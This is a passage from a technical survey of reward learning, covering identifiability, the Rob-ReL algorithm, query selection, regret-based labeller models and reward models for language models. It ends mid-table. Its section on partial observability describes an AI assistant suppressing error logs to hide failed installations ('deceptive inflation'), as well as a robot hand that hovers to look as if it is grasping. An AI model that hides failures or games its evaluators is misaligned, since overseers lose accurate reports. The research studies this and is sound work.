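The centre can lie outside the set of compatible rewards. In an earlier version of their paper, *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli consider a driver who is late and drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50. One compatible reward implies that this driver always speeds, and the other that the driver speeds only when late. The learner should predict 75 km/h for a day when the driver isn't late, because that is wrong by at most 25 km/h. Neither compatible reward gives this prediction, so it is known to be false when the learner makes it.

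The centre of a set of compatible rewards can lie outside the set even if the set is convex, meaning that it contains all weighted averages of its members. An example with three features is the set of all weighted averages of (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). If the distance between two rewards is the largest difference in any feature weight, the centre is (0, 0, 0), which is at distance 1 from all four corners. It isn't in the set, because every member's feature weights add up to at least 1. With only two features, a convex set always contains at least one centre for this distance.

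When the loss is a metric, which means that it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, a centre can at best halve the worst-case error. Let D be the distance between the two compatible rewards that are farthest apart. An arbitrary compatible reward can be wrong by D. The distances from any output to those two rewards add up to at least D, so one of them is at least D/2. With the sup norm, the centre always achieves D/2. With Euclidean distance, its error may be larger, but is never more than about 71% of D. If the compatible rewards are the corners of an equilateral triangle, it is 58%.

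If the distance is poorly suited to the task, even the best centre under that distance may be too. For the triangle of coffee weights, the centre under the sup norm is (0.5, 0.5). A robot with these weights would be indifferent between the two routes in the first query, although the labeller has already said which is better.

When the loss measures how well the robot plans, the triangle inequality can fail and the saving can be much larger. In the earlier example of an expert who picks a from four options, an agent that plans with a compatible constant reward could lose 0.8. If it instead plans with any reward under which a is the only best option, it chooses a and loses nothing under any compatible reward.

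### Rob-ReL

Lazzati and Metelli turn this approach into an algorithm for estimating how much better one policy is than another. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL (Robustness for Reward Learning), accepts noiseless comparisons of trajectories and of policies, as well as demonstrations by someone whose return is within a stated amount of the best possible. It outputs a number, and the loss is the distance between that number and the true difference in expected return.

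The best output is the midpoint of the possible range. In the coffee example, the lead of a route with d = (3, −2) is 0, 1 and −0.5 at the three corners of the triangle. A linear function takes its extreme values at corners, so the lead is between −0.5 and 1. The learner outputs the midpoint, 0.25, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.75. The true lead is 0.2.

Rob-ReL finds this range for policies in four steps:

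1. Estimate from recorded runs how often each policy visits each state and action at each stage. For demonstrations, also explore the environment to estimate its transition probabilities.
2. Find the smallest difference in return, m, among the rewards that fit the feedback. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the reward to lower the difference, while increasing a penalty on every piece of feedback that the current reward contradicts. It then averages the rewards from all iterations.
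3. Find the largest difference, M, in the same way.
4. Output (M + m)/2, with (M − m)/2 as the guaranteed error.

Steps 2 and 3 are convex problems, so the search can't get stuck in a local optimum. If the feedback consists only of comparisons, both steps are linear programs.

The main theorem guarantees with probability 1 − δ that the estimation and the search add at most ε to the worst-case error. It requires on the order of

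SAH⁵ log(1/δ) / (ε²ξ²)

recorded runs of each policy, and more exploration for demonstrations. Here ξ is a margin by which at least one reward satisfies all the feedback. Informative feedback leaves a narrow compatible set with a small margin, so the bound grows as the feedback improves. For 12 states, three actions, five stages and ε = ξ = 0.1, it exceeds a billion runs even before constants and logarithms.

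Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the algorithm with a three-lane road on which an agent passes balls, squares and triangles. Alice assigns these rewards of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, respectively. The learner estimates how much Alice prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. The true difference is 0.39. The learner receives six pieces of feedback (one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons), and the rewards consistent with them form a polytope in three-dimensional space.

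After 1,200 iterations, Rob-ReL found that the difference could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. It therefore output the midpoint, 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, and the actual error was 0.19. A learner that picked an arbitrary compatible reward could have been wrong by 1.64 if its pick and the truth had been at opposite ends of the range. Given Alice's actual rewards, that learner's largest possible error was 1.01. The range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback don't establish which policy Alice prefers. The simulation used exact policies and transition probabilities, so it didn't test the estimation step.

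### Worst cases and averages

Planning for the worst case can increase the average error if the worst case is rare. Suppose that of 100 drivers who speed when they are late, 95 keep to the 50 km/h limit otherwise and five drive at 100. A prediction of 75 km/h is wrong by 25 for every driver. A prediction of 50 is right for 95 drivers and wrong by 50 for the other five, so its average error is 2.5.

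To use averages, the learner needs a probability distribution over rewards. Lazzati and Metelli assume none is available, so they use the worst case. Ha and colleagues instead treat every member of the compatible set as equally likely, and average over the set to measure how much two people's partly known preferences differ. But what "equally likely" means depends on how we describe the set. In the coffee example, suppose the robot's decision depends on whether the person's weight is less than 1.5 times the laptop's. The probability that it is less is 67% if all points in the triangle are equally likely, 61% if all directions in the wedge are, and 50% if all ratios between 1 and 2 are.

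Minimising the worst-case loss is also less cautious than maximising the lowest possible return, because Lazzati and Metelli measure loss against the best achievable return under the same reward. Suppose a safe option is worth 0.1 under both of two compatible rewards, and a risky one is worth 0 under one and 1 under the other. A learner that maximised the lowest possible return would choose the safe option. But the loss from the safe option can be as high as 0.9, compared with at most 0.1 for the risky one, so a learner that minimised the worst-case loss would choose the risky one.

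Labeller mistakes are a more serious problem for the worst-case approach. A Bradley-Terry labeller with the true coffee weights would answer the first query wrongly 45% of the time. If the learner treated that wrong answer as noiseless, it would discard the true weights, and its error guarantee would no longer hold. A learner that keeps a probability distribution would only make the true weights somewhat less likely, and later answers could correct this. Assumptions about demonstrators carry a similar risk. Lazzati and Metelli note that assuming a demonstrator is exactly optimal shrinks the compatible set and the calculated error, but may introduce another error that the calculation doesn't include.

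### Choosing the next query

If the learner can make another query, Lazzati and Metelli suggest choosing the one whose least helpful answer lowers the guaranteed error the most. For the coffee route with d = (3, −2), the guaranteed error was 0.75. Asking the labeller to compare these two routes would reduce it to 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the answer, a reduction of at least 0.25.

Most methods for choosing queries instead try to reduce uncertainty about the weights. In volume removal, the learner chooses the query guaranteed to remove the most from the set of possible weights, whatever the answer. The ideal query cuts the set in half when answers are noiseless. Noisy answers don't rule out any weights, so the learner multiplies the probability of each candidate by the probability of the observed answer under that candidate. The removed volume is then the total probability lost before rescaling.

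Information gain compares two kinds of uncertainty about the answer:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w)

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the weights.

Suppose the learner considers two weight vectors equally likely and the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model:

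| Difference between the routes | First route wins if w = (0.6, 0.8) | First route wins if w = (0.8, 0.6) | Probability removed, at least | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| (1, −1) | 45% | 55% | 50% | 0.007 bits |
| (5, −5) | 27% | 73% | 50% | 0.160 bits |
| (5, 5) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0 bits |

Volume removal rates the first three queries equally, although the first compares two identical routes and teaches the learner nothing. Information gain favours the third, where the two candidates predict clearly different answers. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) reports that information gain also outperformed volume removal in earlier experiments.

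Ellis and colleagues criticise information gain for treating all uncertainty about the weights as equally important. Suppose the robot only has to choose between two coffee routes with d = (5, −1). The first route is better for every nonzero pair of weights in the wedge, so the decision is already settled, but queries chosen by information gain would continue to narrow the wedge.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had similarly argued in 2017 that a learner only needs to identify a reward function up to behavioural equivalence. Two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent in this sense if adding either to the known reward of any task gives the same optimal policies. Only rewards that differ by a constant meet this condition, because it must hold for every possible task. For a single task, many more rewards may be equivalent.

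The learner can focus on behaviour by choosing queries according to maximum regret. It finds two plausible weight vectors for which mistaking one for the other would lead to a much worse trajectory, then shows the labeller the best trajectory for each. Ellis and colleagues report that this method finds the best trajectory faster than choosing queries by information gain, but it requires a way to compute the best trajectory for any weights.

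Their own method lets the user define a score f(w, w′) for how well two sets of weights agree, for example on how to rank trajectories. For each possible query and answer, the learner updates its distribution and calculates the average agreement between two independent draws from it. The learner asks the query with the highest expected agreement. Once all plausible weights agree on everything f measures, further questions have no value. To save computation, the learner can draw weights once from its current distribution and reweight them for each possible answer.

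Ellis and colleagues tested this in three settings where the reward had to transfer from one domain to another. In the first, ten of the learner's 15 features had a different distribution in the new environment. In the second, the learner worked out where a robot arm should hold a spoon to feed a patient, then applied the reward to a different arm. In the third, it learned about writing quality from comments in a Reddit forum for veterinary questions, then applied the reward to a philosophy forum. The new method outperformed information gain in all three, by up to 85%. Simulated labellers gave all the answers, and they agreed with the true reward about 95% of the time. Matching the score to the final measure didn't always help. In the Reddit test, the version that scored agreement on answers eventually beat the version designed for that measure.

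### Questions about neglected features

A robot often starts with demonstrations, which may be misleading. Someone who concentrates on keeping a knife away from the stove may forget to keep it away from a person. When the robot then chooses queries by information gain, it starts from a distribution that gives high probability to the wrong values for how much distance from the person matters, and the first queries have to correct this error.

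Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, correct the starting distribution before the first query. They use an earlier method of theirs to sort the features into those the demonstrations taught well, those the demonstrations neglected, and those a language model judges irrelevant to the task. The learner keeps its inferences about the well-taught features, discards its inferences about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so the learner asks about them when it selects queries by ordinary information gain.

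Merker and colleagues tested this in two simulated scenes, in which a robot arm carried a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two relevant features. This gave 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, each repeated with five random seeds. They measured the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned weights ranked highest. Compared with standard active learning, the corrected distribution raised this average by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and the direction the utensil pointed. A method that kept the misleading distribution but aimed its queries at the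 neglected features learned more slowly.

Merker and colleagues also tried telling the labeller which feature to focus on. In simulations with one neglected feature, this helped for the first few queries, but then performance declined. The half-space picture suggests why. If a labeller considers only the distance to the person, all difference vectors effectively point along one axis. Noiseless answers then reveal only whether the person's weight is positive, and none directly compares the person with the laptop.

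In a user study, 12 people answered ten queries for each of two coffee tasks under four conditions. Correcting the distribution and explaining the query each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them worked best. Explanations also reduced reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but participants didn't rank the conditions with explanations significantly higher. The tasks were easier for the learner than real use would be, because participants were told what the robot should prioritize, the demonstrations came from a simulated teacher, and the learner was told exactly which feature the demonstrations had neglected. In the simulations, where the learner had to infer the neglected feature, it sometimes discarded good information about a feature it had learned well from the demonstrations.

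### Checking a reward without learning it

Sometimes the person already knows the reward and wants to check whether a robot shares it. In that case, the robot answers the preference queries. Brown and colleagues call this value alignment verification and compare it to a driving test.

The tester doesn't need to find the robot's weights, only to check that they lead to acceptable behaviour. Brown and colleagues assume that the robot always acts optimally for some weights w′ on the same features. For every state, they compare an optimal action a with a worse action b according to the human's reward, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. If Φ(s, a) and Φ(s, b) are the expected feature totals, the robot passes if

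w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for all such comparisons. These half-spaces form the aligned reward polytope. Any robot whose weights lie inside it chooses only policies that are optimal for the human. The inequality must be strict, because a robot with weights of zero could otherwise pass and then do anything.

Linear programming can remove the many redundant half-spaces, so the test needs only enough trajectory comparisons to establish the remaining conditions. Suppose a coffee robot behaves acceptably whenever it values clearance from the person between one and two times as much as clearance from the laptop. The queries with d = (1, −1) and d = (2, −1) are then a complete test. Learning the ratio to within 0.01 would take seven more queries, even if each one halved the remaining range.

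In a small grid world with a goal, ordinary ground and water, two preference queries were enough to verify any robot of the assumed kind. One checked that the robot preferred reaching the goal to walking further, and the other that it preferred walking on the ground to entering the water.

If the human can't write down the reward, the tester first has to learn about it from the human's preferences. In a simulated driving task, a test with six questions classified all the test rewards correctly, but the questions came from 100 preferences that a simulated human had already supplied. This approach saves effort when the same test can check many robots. In a pilot with real human preferences, the test was 72% accurate.

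Brown and colleagues also prove that two tests can be enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward. The number of tests needed to learn the reward to a given precision grows with the logarithm of the number of states. In both cases, however, the tester can design any environment and see the robot's entire policy in it, which gives far more information than one preference answer. If the tester can only watch individual actions, no finite test can give certainty, because a robot that acts correctly in a state may act differently the next time.

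## Labellers who judge something other than the return

So far, labellers have judged behaviour by its return, or by the expected return of a gamble. If they answered the same queries by a different rule, their answers could determine more or less about the reward, so identifiability depends on the response model as well as the queries. A learner that assumed the wrong rule could also draw false conclusions from perfect data. Researchers have studied two such rules in detail. Under the first, the labeller judges how good the agent's decisions were, and under the second, the labeller judges by the return but sees only part of what happened.

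### Judging decisions by their regret

Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so a Bradley-Terry labeller would pick each half the time, although most people would presumably prefer the first.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that labellers judge a clip by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of optimal behaviour. Let V(s) be the highest expected return available from state s. If nothing is random, then

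regret(clip) = V(first state) − (return of the clip + V(last state))

The robot that approaches the goal starts where V is −5 and ends where V is −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The robot that walks away ends where V is −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If we put the difference in regret into the logistic function instead of the difference in return, the labeller prefers the clip of the robot approaching the goal 98% of the time.

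When outcomes are random, regret measures the quality of the decisions rather than luck. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let V(s) be the highest Q(s, a) over all actions. Each step adds V(s) − Q(s, a) to the regret, whatever happens next. For example, buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins.

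In the four-option problem, the regrets of a, b, c and d are 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. They differ by the same amounts as the rewards, so the two response models predict the same answers. Their predictions match whenever outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

### What regret-based answers determine

Knox and colleagues define when a preference model is identifiable. They suppose that the labeller compares every pair of n-step clips infinitely often, and that the learner knows the environment but not the reward function or the discount factor. The learner then picks a reward function and discount factor that make the labeller's answers most likely. The preference model is identifiable if, for every environment and every n, any pair the learner might pick has exactly the same optimal policies as the true pair.

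Their Theorem 3.1 states that regret-based answers pass this test. The proof has four steps:

1. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the clip is optimal.
2. The labeller picks the clip with less regret more than half the time. The clips that no other clip beats in a majority of answers are therefore the optimal ones.
3. An action is optimal in a state exactly when it appears in that state in one of these clips.
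4. The fitted reward function reproduces all the choice probabilities, so it has the same unbeaten clips, the same optimal actions and the same optimal policies.

The argument works for any response model, logistic or not, in which labellers choose the option with less regret more than half the time, and choose each option half the time when the regrets are equal. This includes models where the answers have no noise.

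If the answers do follow the logistic function and the learner knows the discount factor, comparisons of single steps give the exact regret of every action, because every state has some action with zero regret. These regrets fix A in the earlier formula for the rewards that explain an expert, but leave V free. A policy's expected return equals V at the start minus its expected total regret, so all compatible reward functions rank all policies alike. The reward functions can still be far apart, and their optimal policies may differ if the transition probabilities change.

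### Where return-based answers fail the same test

Knox and colleagues give several counterexamples for labellers who judge by the return. One resembles the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, where noiseless answers reveal only the order of the outcomes. The safe action is worth 0, and the risky one either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal probability. A labeller who judges by regret would prefer the risky action if the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and the safe action if the prize is 9.

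Return-based answers can also fail without randomness. Suppose an agent can go from the start to the exit either directly, in one step, or through a side room, and the labeller compares one-step clips.

| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Direct step to the exit | −4 | −4 |
| Every other step | −1 | −3 |
| Return of the route through the side room | −2 | −6 |
| Regret of the direct step | 2 | 0 |
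| Regret of stepping into the side room | 0 | 2 |

The two reward functions have different best routes, but under both, a noiseless labeller who judges by the return ranks the direct step below all the others, which tie. Comparing the direct step with the whole route through the side room would distinguish the two reward functions, but the clips would have different lengths. Knox and colleagues construct similar examples for every fixed clip length by lengthening the longer route.

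Noisy answers don't resolve the ambiguity in the researchers' next counterexample. When labellers compare clips of equal length by return, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change their answers. The constant is harmless if every run has the same length, but it can change the best policy if the agent can influence when a run ends. If a robot loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 to every reward makes it gain 1 per step, and its best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever. In the researchers' grid worlds, learning with the return model failed catastrophically until they added a workaround. Labels based on regret would distinguish the two reward functions, because a step towards the goal is optimal under one and a mistake under the other.

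One-step clips also give no information about the discount factor γ if the labeller judges by the return. An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after two steps should wait if γ is 0.9, because the later reward is then worth 1.62, but not if γ is 0.5, because it is then worth 0.5. Regret, however, depends on γ even for a single step, because V does.

These failures don't contradict the earlier theorem by Skalse and colleagues about Bradley-Terry comparisons of fragments. That theorem assumes a known discount factor and allows fragments of different lengths. Both papers use the same return model but different queries.

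### A test with human labellers

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin added $1 and a roadblock cost $1. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the game. Participants played practice rounds and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, choosing one clip or answering "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers and removed participants who did badly on comprehension questions or preferred hitting a sheep. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

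They then measured how well each model predicted answers it had not been fitted to, using the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed answer, where lower is better. Random guessing scores 0.69, the return model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57. These correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the observed answer. The regret model is better, but neither predicts individual answers well. Part of each model's score is unavoidable, because no model of this kind can score below 0.69 on an answer of "same".

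The data also show directly that people consider more than the return. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in return, participants tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

When the researchers learned rewards from large parts of the data, both models led to nearly optimal policies. With only about 20 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the answers solely to help the return model, and without them that model's policy was worse than acting at random.

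The participants knew the reward function because they had learned it from the game, in dollars. In most tasks that call for reward learning, people don't have this knowledge. The game also had no randomness, so the experiment can't show whether people judge decisions separately from luck.

### Wrong beliefs and wrong models

A labeller who judges by regret has to know what optimal behaviour is, which requires correct beliefs about the environment. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which those beliefs are wrong. A robot is near the left edge of a grid, and a treasure lies far to the right. The labeller wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left re-enters on the right, and so prefers clips in which it moves left. If the learning algorithm uses the true map and models the labeller as knowing it, it can fit these preferences only by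 assigning a large reward to the left edge.

Marklund and Van Roy suggest a third way to score a clip, the bootstrapped return, which is the clip's return plus the labeller's estimate, right or wrong, of the return after its last state. The learner estimates the rewards and the labeller's expectations together. If two clips end in the same state, the expectations cancel and the labeller's answer depends only on the rewards. For the labeller with the wrong map, the learner would find high expectations at the left edge but no reward there.

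The alignment theorem has two assumptions. First, the labeller's preferences between endless runs, and between gambles over them, must follow some reward function. Second, the labeller must compare clips by comparing the futures expected to follow them, under one fixed idea of how the agent and the environment behave. If both hold, and a reward function combined with a set of expectations reproduces the labeller's ranking of clips, then that reward function also ranks the endless runs and gambles correctly.

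In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, two artificial labellers wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one believed the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 answers to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the labellers' expectations varied more between states, and faster when both clips in a comparison ended in the same state.

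The following table, adapted from Marklund and Van Roy, shows whether a learner with unlimited answers and the correct map obtains a reward function that serves the labeller's goals.

| The labeller judges by | Learner assumes return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | yes | no | yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | no | no | no |
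| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

The bootstrapped model covers return-based answers because the learner can set all expectations to zero. It is riskier to assume that the labeller judges by regret when they judge by the return. Suppose each step spent staying in a good state gives a reward of -0.1, leaving it gives 0, and every step in a bad state gives -1. A labeller who compares the returns of single steps prefers leaving to staying. A learner that interprets this preference as meaning that leaving has less regret concludes that leaving is optimal and sends the agent to the bad state.

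The opposite mistake can also reverse a preference. Suppose two clips each show one action, with rewards of 0 and 0.5. The labeller expects a further return of 1 from the state where the first clip ends, and −1 from the state where the second ends. Adding these to the rewards gives scores of 1 and −0.5, so the labeller prefers the first clip even though its action has the lower reward. A learner that assumes the labeller compares only the returns within the clips will infer that the first action has the higher reward. How badly the learner goes wrong depends on how often such pairs occur.

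If a labeller with correct beliefs judges by regret, but the learner assumes they judge by return, the learner gives each action a reward equal to minus its regret. An agent trained on this reward behaves correctly only while the environment stays the same. Moving towards the goal has zero reward, so if a wall later blocks the way, the agent can push against it forever without penalty. If the labeller's beliefs are wrong, the same problem arises even without a change in the environment, because a labeller who believes there is an opening at the edge of the grid sees no mistake in walking into the wall there.

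### Labellers who see only part of what happened

Marklund and Van Roy assume that the labeller sees every state in a clip. *When Your AIs Deceive You* drops this assumption. The labeller sees a record o, such as a log file, and forms beliefs about which trajectory produced it. We can write these beliefs as a matrix B with one row for each possible record and one column for each trajectory. Each entry is the probability the labeller gives to that trajectory after seeing that record. If G lists the returns of all trajectories, then BG lists the expected return of each record, and the labeller answers according to

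P(o preferred to o′) = g((BG)(o) − (BG)(o′))

where g is the logistic function. The beliefs may be reasonable or not, as long as each row adds up to 1. A learner that ignores the difference between a trajectory and its record will treat the values in BG as if they were true returns.

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant first installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can run a command that suppresses error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log, though a success still appears there. The labeller would subtract another 1 for a hidden failure.

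Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When only the driver appears in the log, the labeller thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failure. The expected return of this log is then (1 − 5)/2 = −2.

| What the assistant does after installing the driver | True expected return | Expected return as the labeller judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
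| Tries to install CUDA and logs errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and suppresses errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

Suppressing errors replaces a visible failure, which the labeller values at −4, with an ambiguous log worth −2. The learned reward therefore favours hiding failures, although the labeller disapproves of it. More data won't help, because the answers accurately reflect what the labeller believes. The learned reward would stop favouring it only if the labeller became more suspicious and put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6.

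A labeller's suspicion causes a different problem when CUDA is unlikely to install. If the chance of success is 10%, stopping is best, with a return of 1. But a labeller who is 90% sure that a log mentioning only the driver hides a failure will estimate the return from stopping at −4.4. The labeller correctly judges that trying openly has an expected return of −2.5, and so prefers it. The assistant therefore makes an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

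The paper calls these two effects deceptive inflation, where the labeller overestimates the learned policy more than the truly optimal one, and overjustification, where the learned policy gives up some return so that the labeller underestimates it less. It proves that at least one must occur if the records are a deterministic function of the states and the learned policy is not truly optimal. Neither would occur if the labeller knew the assistant's policy and reasoned perfectly, because the judged and true expected returns of that policy would be equal.

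### What remains unknown when the learner knows the beliefs

Even if the learner knows B and accounts for the labeller's beliefs, it may not have enough information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the labeller considers both equally likely after seeing the log, the learner can infer only the average of the two returns from the answers, as in the earlier example of identical-looking trajectories. Both returns are really 11, but returns of 21 with suppression and 1 without have the same average. If these were the true returns, suppressing errors would be worth 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8 and logging them −1.5. Two return functions compatible with the same answers therefore lead to opposite decisions. The gap between the two returns can grow without changing their average, so without limits on the rewards the worst-case loss is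 infinite.

The general rule uses a second matrix, Γ, which turns a list of rewards into a list of returns. According to Theorem 5.2, the answers determine the returns up to an additive constant and any member of

ker B ∩ im Γ

The kernel of B (ker B) contains every change to the returns whose expected value under the labeller's beliefs is zero for every record. The image of Γ (im Γ) contains the return functions that some reward function can produce. A change that lies in both sets leaves the labeller's answers the same and keeps the returns consistent with additive rewards. Such changes are harmless if all compatible return functions have the same best policy, and there are no nonzero ones if the two sets have only zero in common.

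Additivity can remove the ambiguity completely. In another example from the paper, the assistant installs Python and then perhaps NumPy, which needs Python. By default, the log shows a NumPy installation only if it fails, so a log that shows only Python could mean that NumPy installed successfully or that the assistant never tried. The other logs are unambiguous: doing nothing is worth 0, trying NumPy without Python is worth −1, and failing to install NumPy after installing Python is worth 0. Because returns are sums, stopping after Python must be worth 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1. If the labeller thinks there is a 10% chance that an ambiguous log means success and values the log at 1.5, installing both packages successfully must be worth (1.5 − 0.9 × 1)/0.1 = 6.

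This calculation requires an accurate value for the labeller's belief. If the learner assumed 9% instead of 10%, it would infer a return of 6.6, and if it assumed 5%, it would infer 11. Theorem 5.4 guarantees that when the ambiguity is zero, sufficiently small errors in B cause errors in the returns that are at most a constant times as large. That constant can be large when the labeller considers an event unlikely.

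The researchers tested both learners in four simulated settings, two for each example. The ordinary learner never chose the best policy. The learner that was given B chose it in three settings, although in one of these it did so by luck, because the answers did not determine the returns. In the fourth setting, which had the same probabilities as the CUDA table, its policy still suppressed errors.

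### Beliefs about features

Nobody could write down B for a realistic task, and people don't form beliefs about entire trajectories. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore describe beliefs in terms of features. Each trajectory has true feature values, the labeller forms beliefs about those values from the record, and the reward gives every feature a weight.

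One example comes from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, but on video it appeared to be grasping it, and people approved. Suppose the features are "holds the ball" and "is near the ball". Grasping has the values (1, 1), hovering (0, 1) and staying away (0, 0). If the labeller mistakes hovering for grasping, they only ever believe the values are (1, 1) or (0, 0). Their answers then determine the sum of the two features' weights, but not how that sum is divided between them.

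By Proposition 2.7 of Lang and Forré, the remaining ambiguity consists of the changes in return caused by weight changes that alter no judgement. By Theorem 2.11, this ambiguity vanishes if the true feature values of every trajectory are a linear combination of believed feature values. In the example, adding one side view in which the labeller recognises hovering is enough, because it supplies the believed values (0, 1). The labeller can still misjudge the other videos without creating ambiguity, because the learner is given the labeller's beliefs about them and can interpret the answers accordingly.

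The theorem assumes that the learner knows the features, the beliefs and the value the labeller assigns to each record exactly. Lang and Forré therefore also consider substitute models that can represent every return function and judgement the true model allows. They propose building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

The learner may also have incomplete information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that sees only observations and estimates the hidden states using a model of the environment learned from data. The error in the estimated reward then has three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as the learner gets more. The second comes from inaccuracies in the model, which more comparisons can't reduce.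 The third is a bias from regularisation, which keeps the estimate stable when the comparisons contain little information about some features.

Errors in the estimated states could build up over time, and Zolnouri and Cayci give a condition that prevents this:

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here κ_P measures how much the possible next states from any two states overlap, and κ_Φ how much their possible observations overlap. Both range from 0 to 1. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, α is 0.5, and the total error is at most 1/(1 − α) = 2 times the bound on the error added in one step. The condition requires a lot of randomness. If two states lead to different next states with certainty, κ_P is zero and α is at least 1, so the theorem doesn't apply. More informative observations should make the states easier to estimate, but they lower κ_Φ and so make the condition harder to satisfy.

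### Unknown response functions and several objectives

A learner may not know the response function at all. If it can assume only that the better option wins more than half the time, it learns no more from the exact frequencies than from noiseless answers. Knox and colleagues' theorem shows that this is still enough to find the optimal policies if the labeller judges by regret. If the labeller judges by the return, Marklund and Van Roy point out that long runs can replace gambles. Suppose the agent in the four-option problem chooses ten times in a row. Choosing b every time gives a return of 6, which is less than the return from seven a's and three d's (6.6) but more than that from six a's and four d's (5.8). The majority answers to these two queries place the reward of b between 60% and 70% of the way from d to a, and longer runs narrow this down to the true 62.5%. Comparisons of single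 choices are also informative if a larger difference in reward always makes the better option more likely to win, as in the earlier comparison of mistakes. Since a beats b as often as c beats d, and more often than b beats c, the reward of b must lie between 50% and 67% of the way from d to a.

A labeller with several objectives, such as speed and safety, may answer that neither option is better. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, from July 2026, extends the Bradley-Terry model to four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. A larger total lead for one option across all objectives makes a clear preference more likely, and a wider spread between its leads makes "incomparable" more likely. If the utilities are weighted sums of known features and the queries are varied enough,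 the answers determine each trajectory's total utility, so the learner can always find the policies with the highest total. The learner can infer less about the separate objectives. Leads of 3 in speed and −1 in safety produce the same answers as leads of 5 and −3 from a labeller half as sensitive to the spread. With two objectives, the only other ambiguity is which objective is which. With three, infinitely many rotations of the utilities leave every total and every spread unchanged, so a lead of 3 on one objective alone may be indistinguishable from a lead of −1 on that objective and 2 on each of the others. If the learner doesn't underestimate the sensitivity, the policies it finds by giving the objectives nearly equal weights are still Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better on one objective without being worse on another. For three objectives and more unequal weights,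 the paper guarantees this only approximately.

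## Reward models for language models: comparisons only between answers to the same prompt

To train a language model on preferences, developers usually show a labeller one prompt and two answers and ask which answer is better. A neural network called a reward model learns from these labels to assign a score r(x, y) to each prompt x and answer y, and the language model then learns to write answers with high scores. Labellers almost never compare answers to different prompts. The comparison graph therefore has at least one separate piece for each prompt, and an answer that nobody sampled isn't connected to anything.

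### A free constant for every prompt

Suppose that a and b, from the earlier example, are answers to one prompt, and c and d are answers to another. As in the earlier case without the query between b and c, nothing connects the two pairs, so all three rows of this table fit a Bradley-Terry labeller's answers equally well:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
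| Second prompt raised by 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Both pairs centred on zero | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

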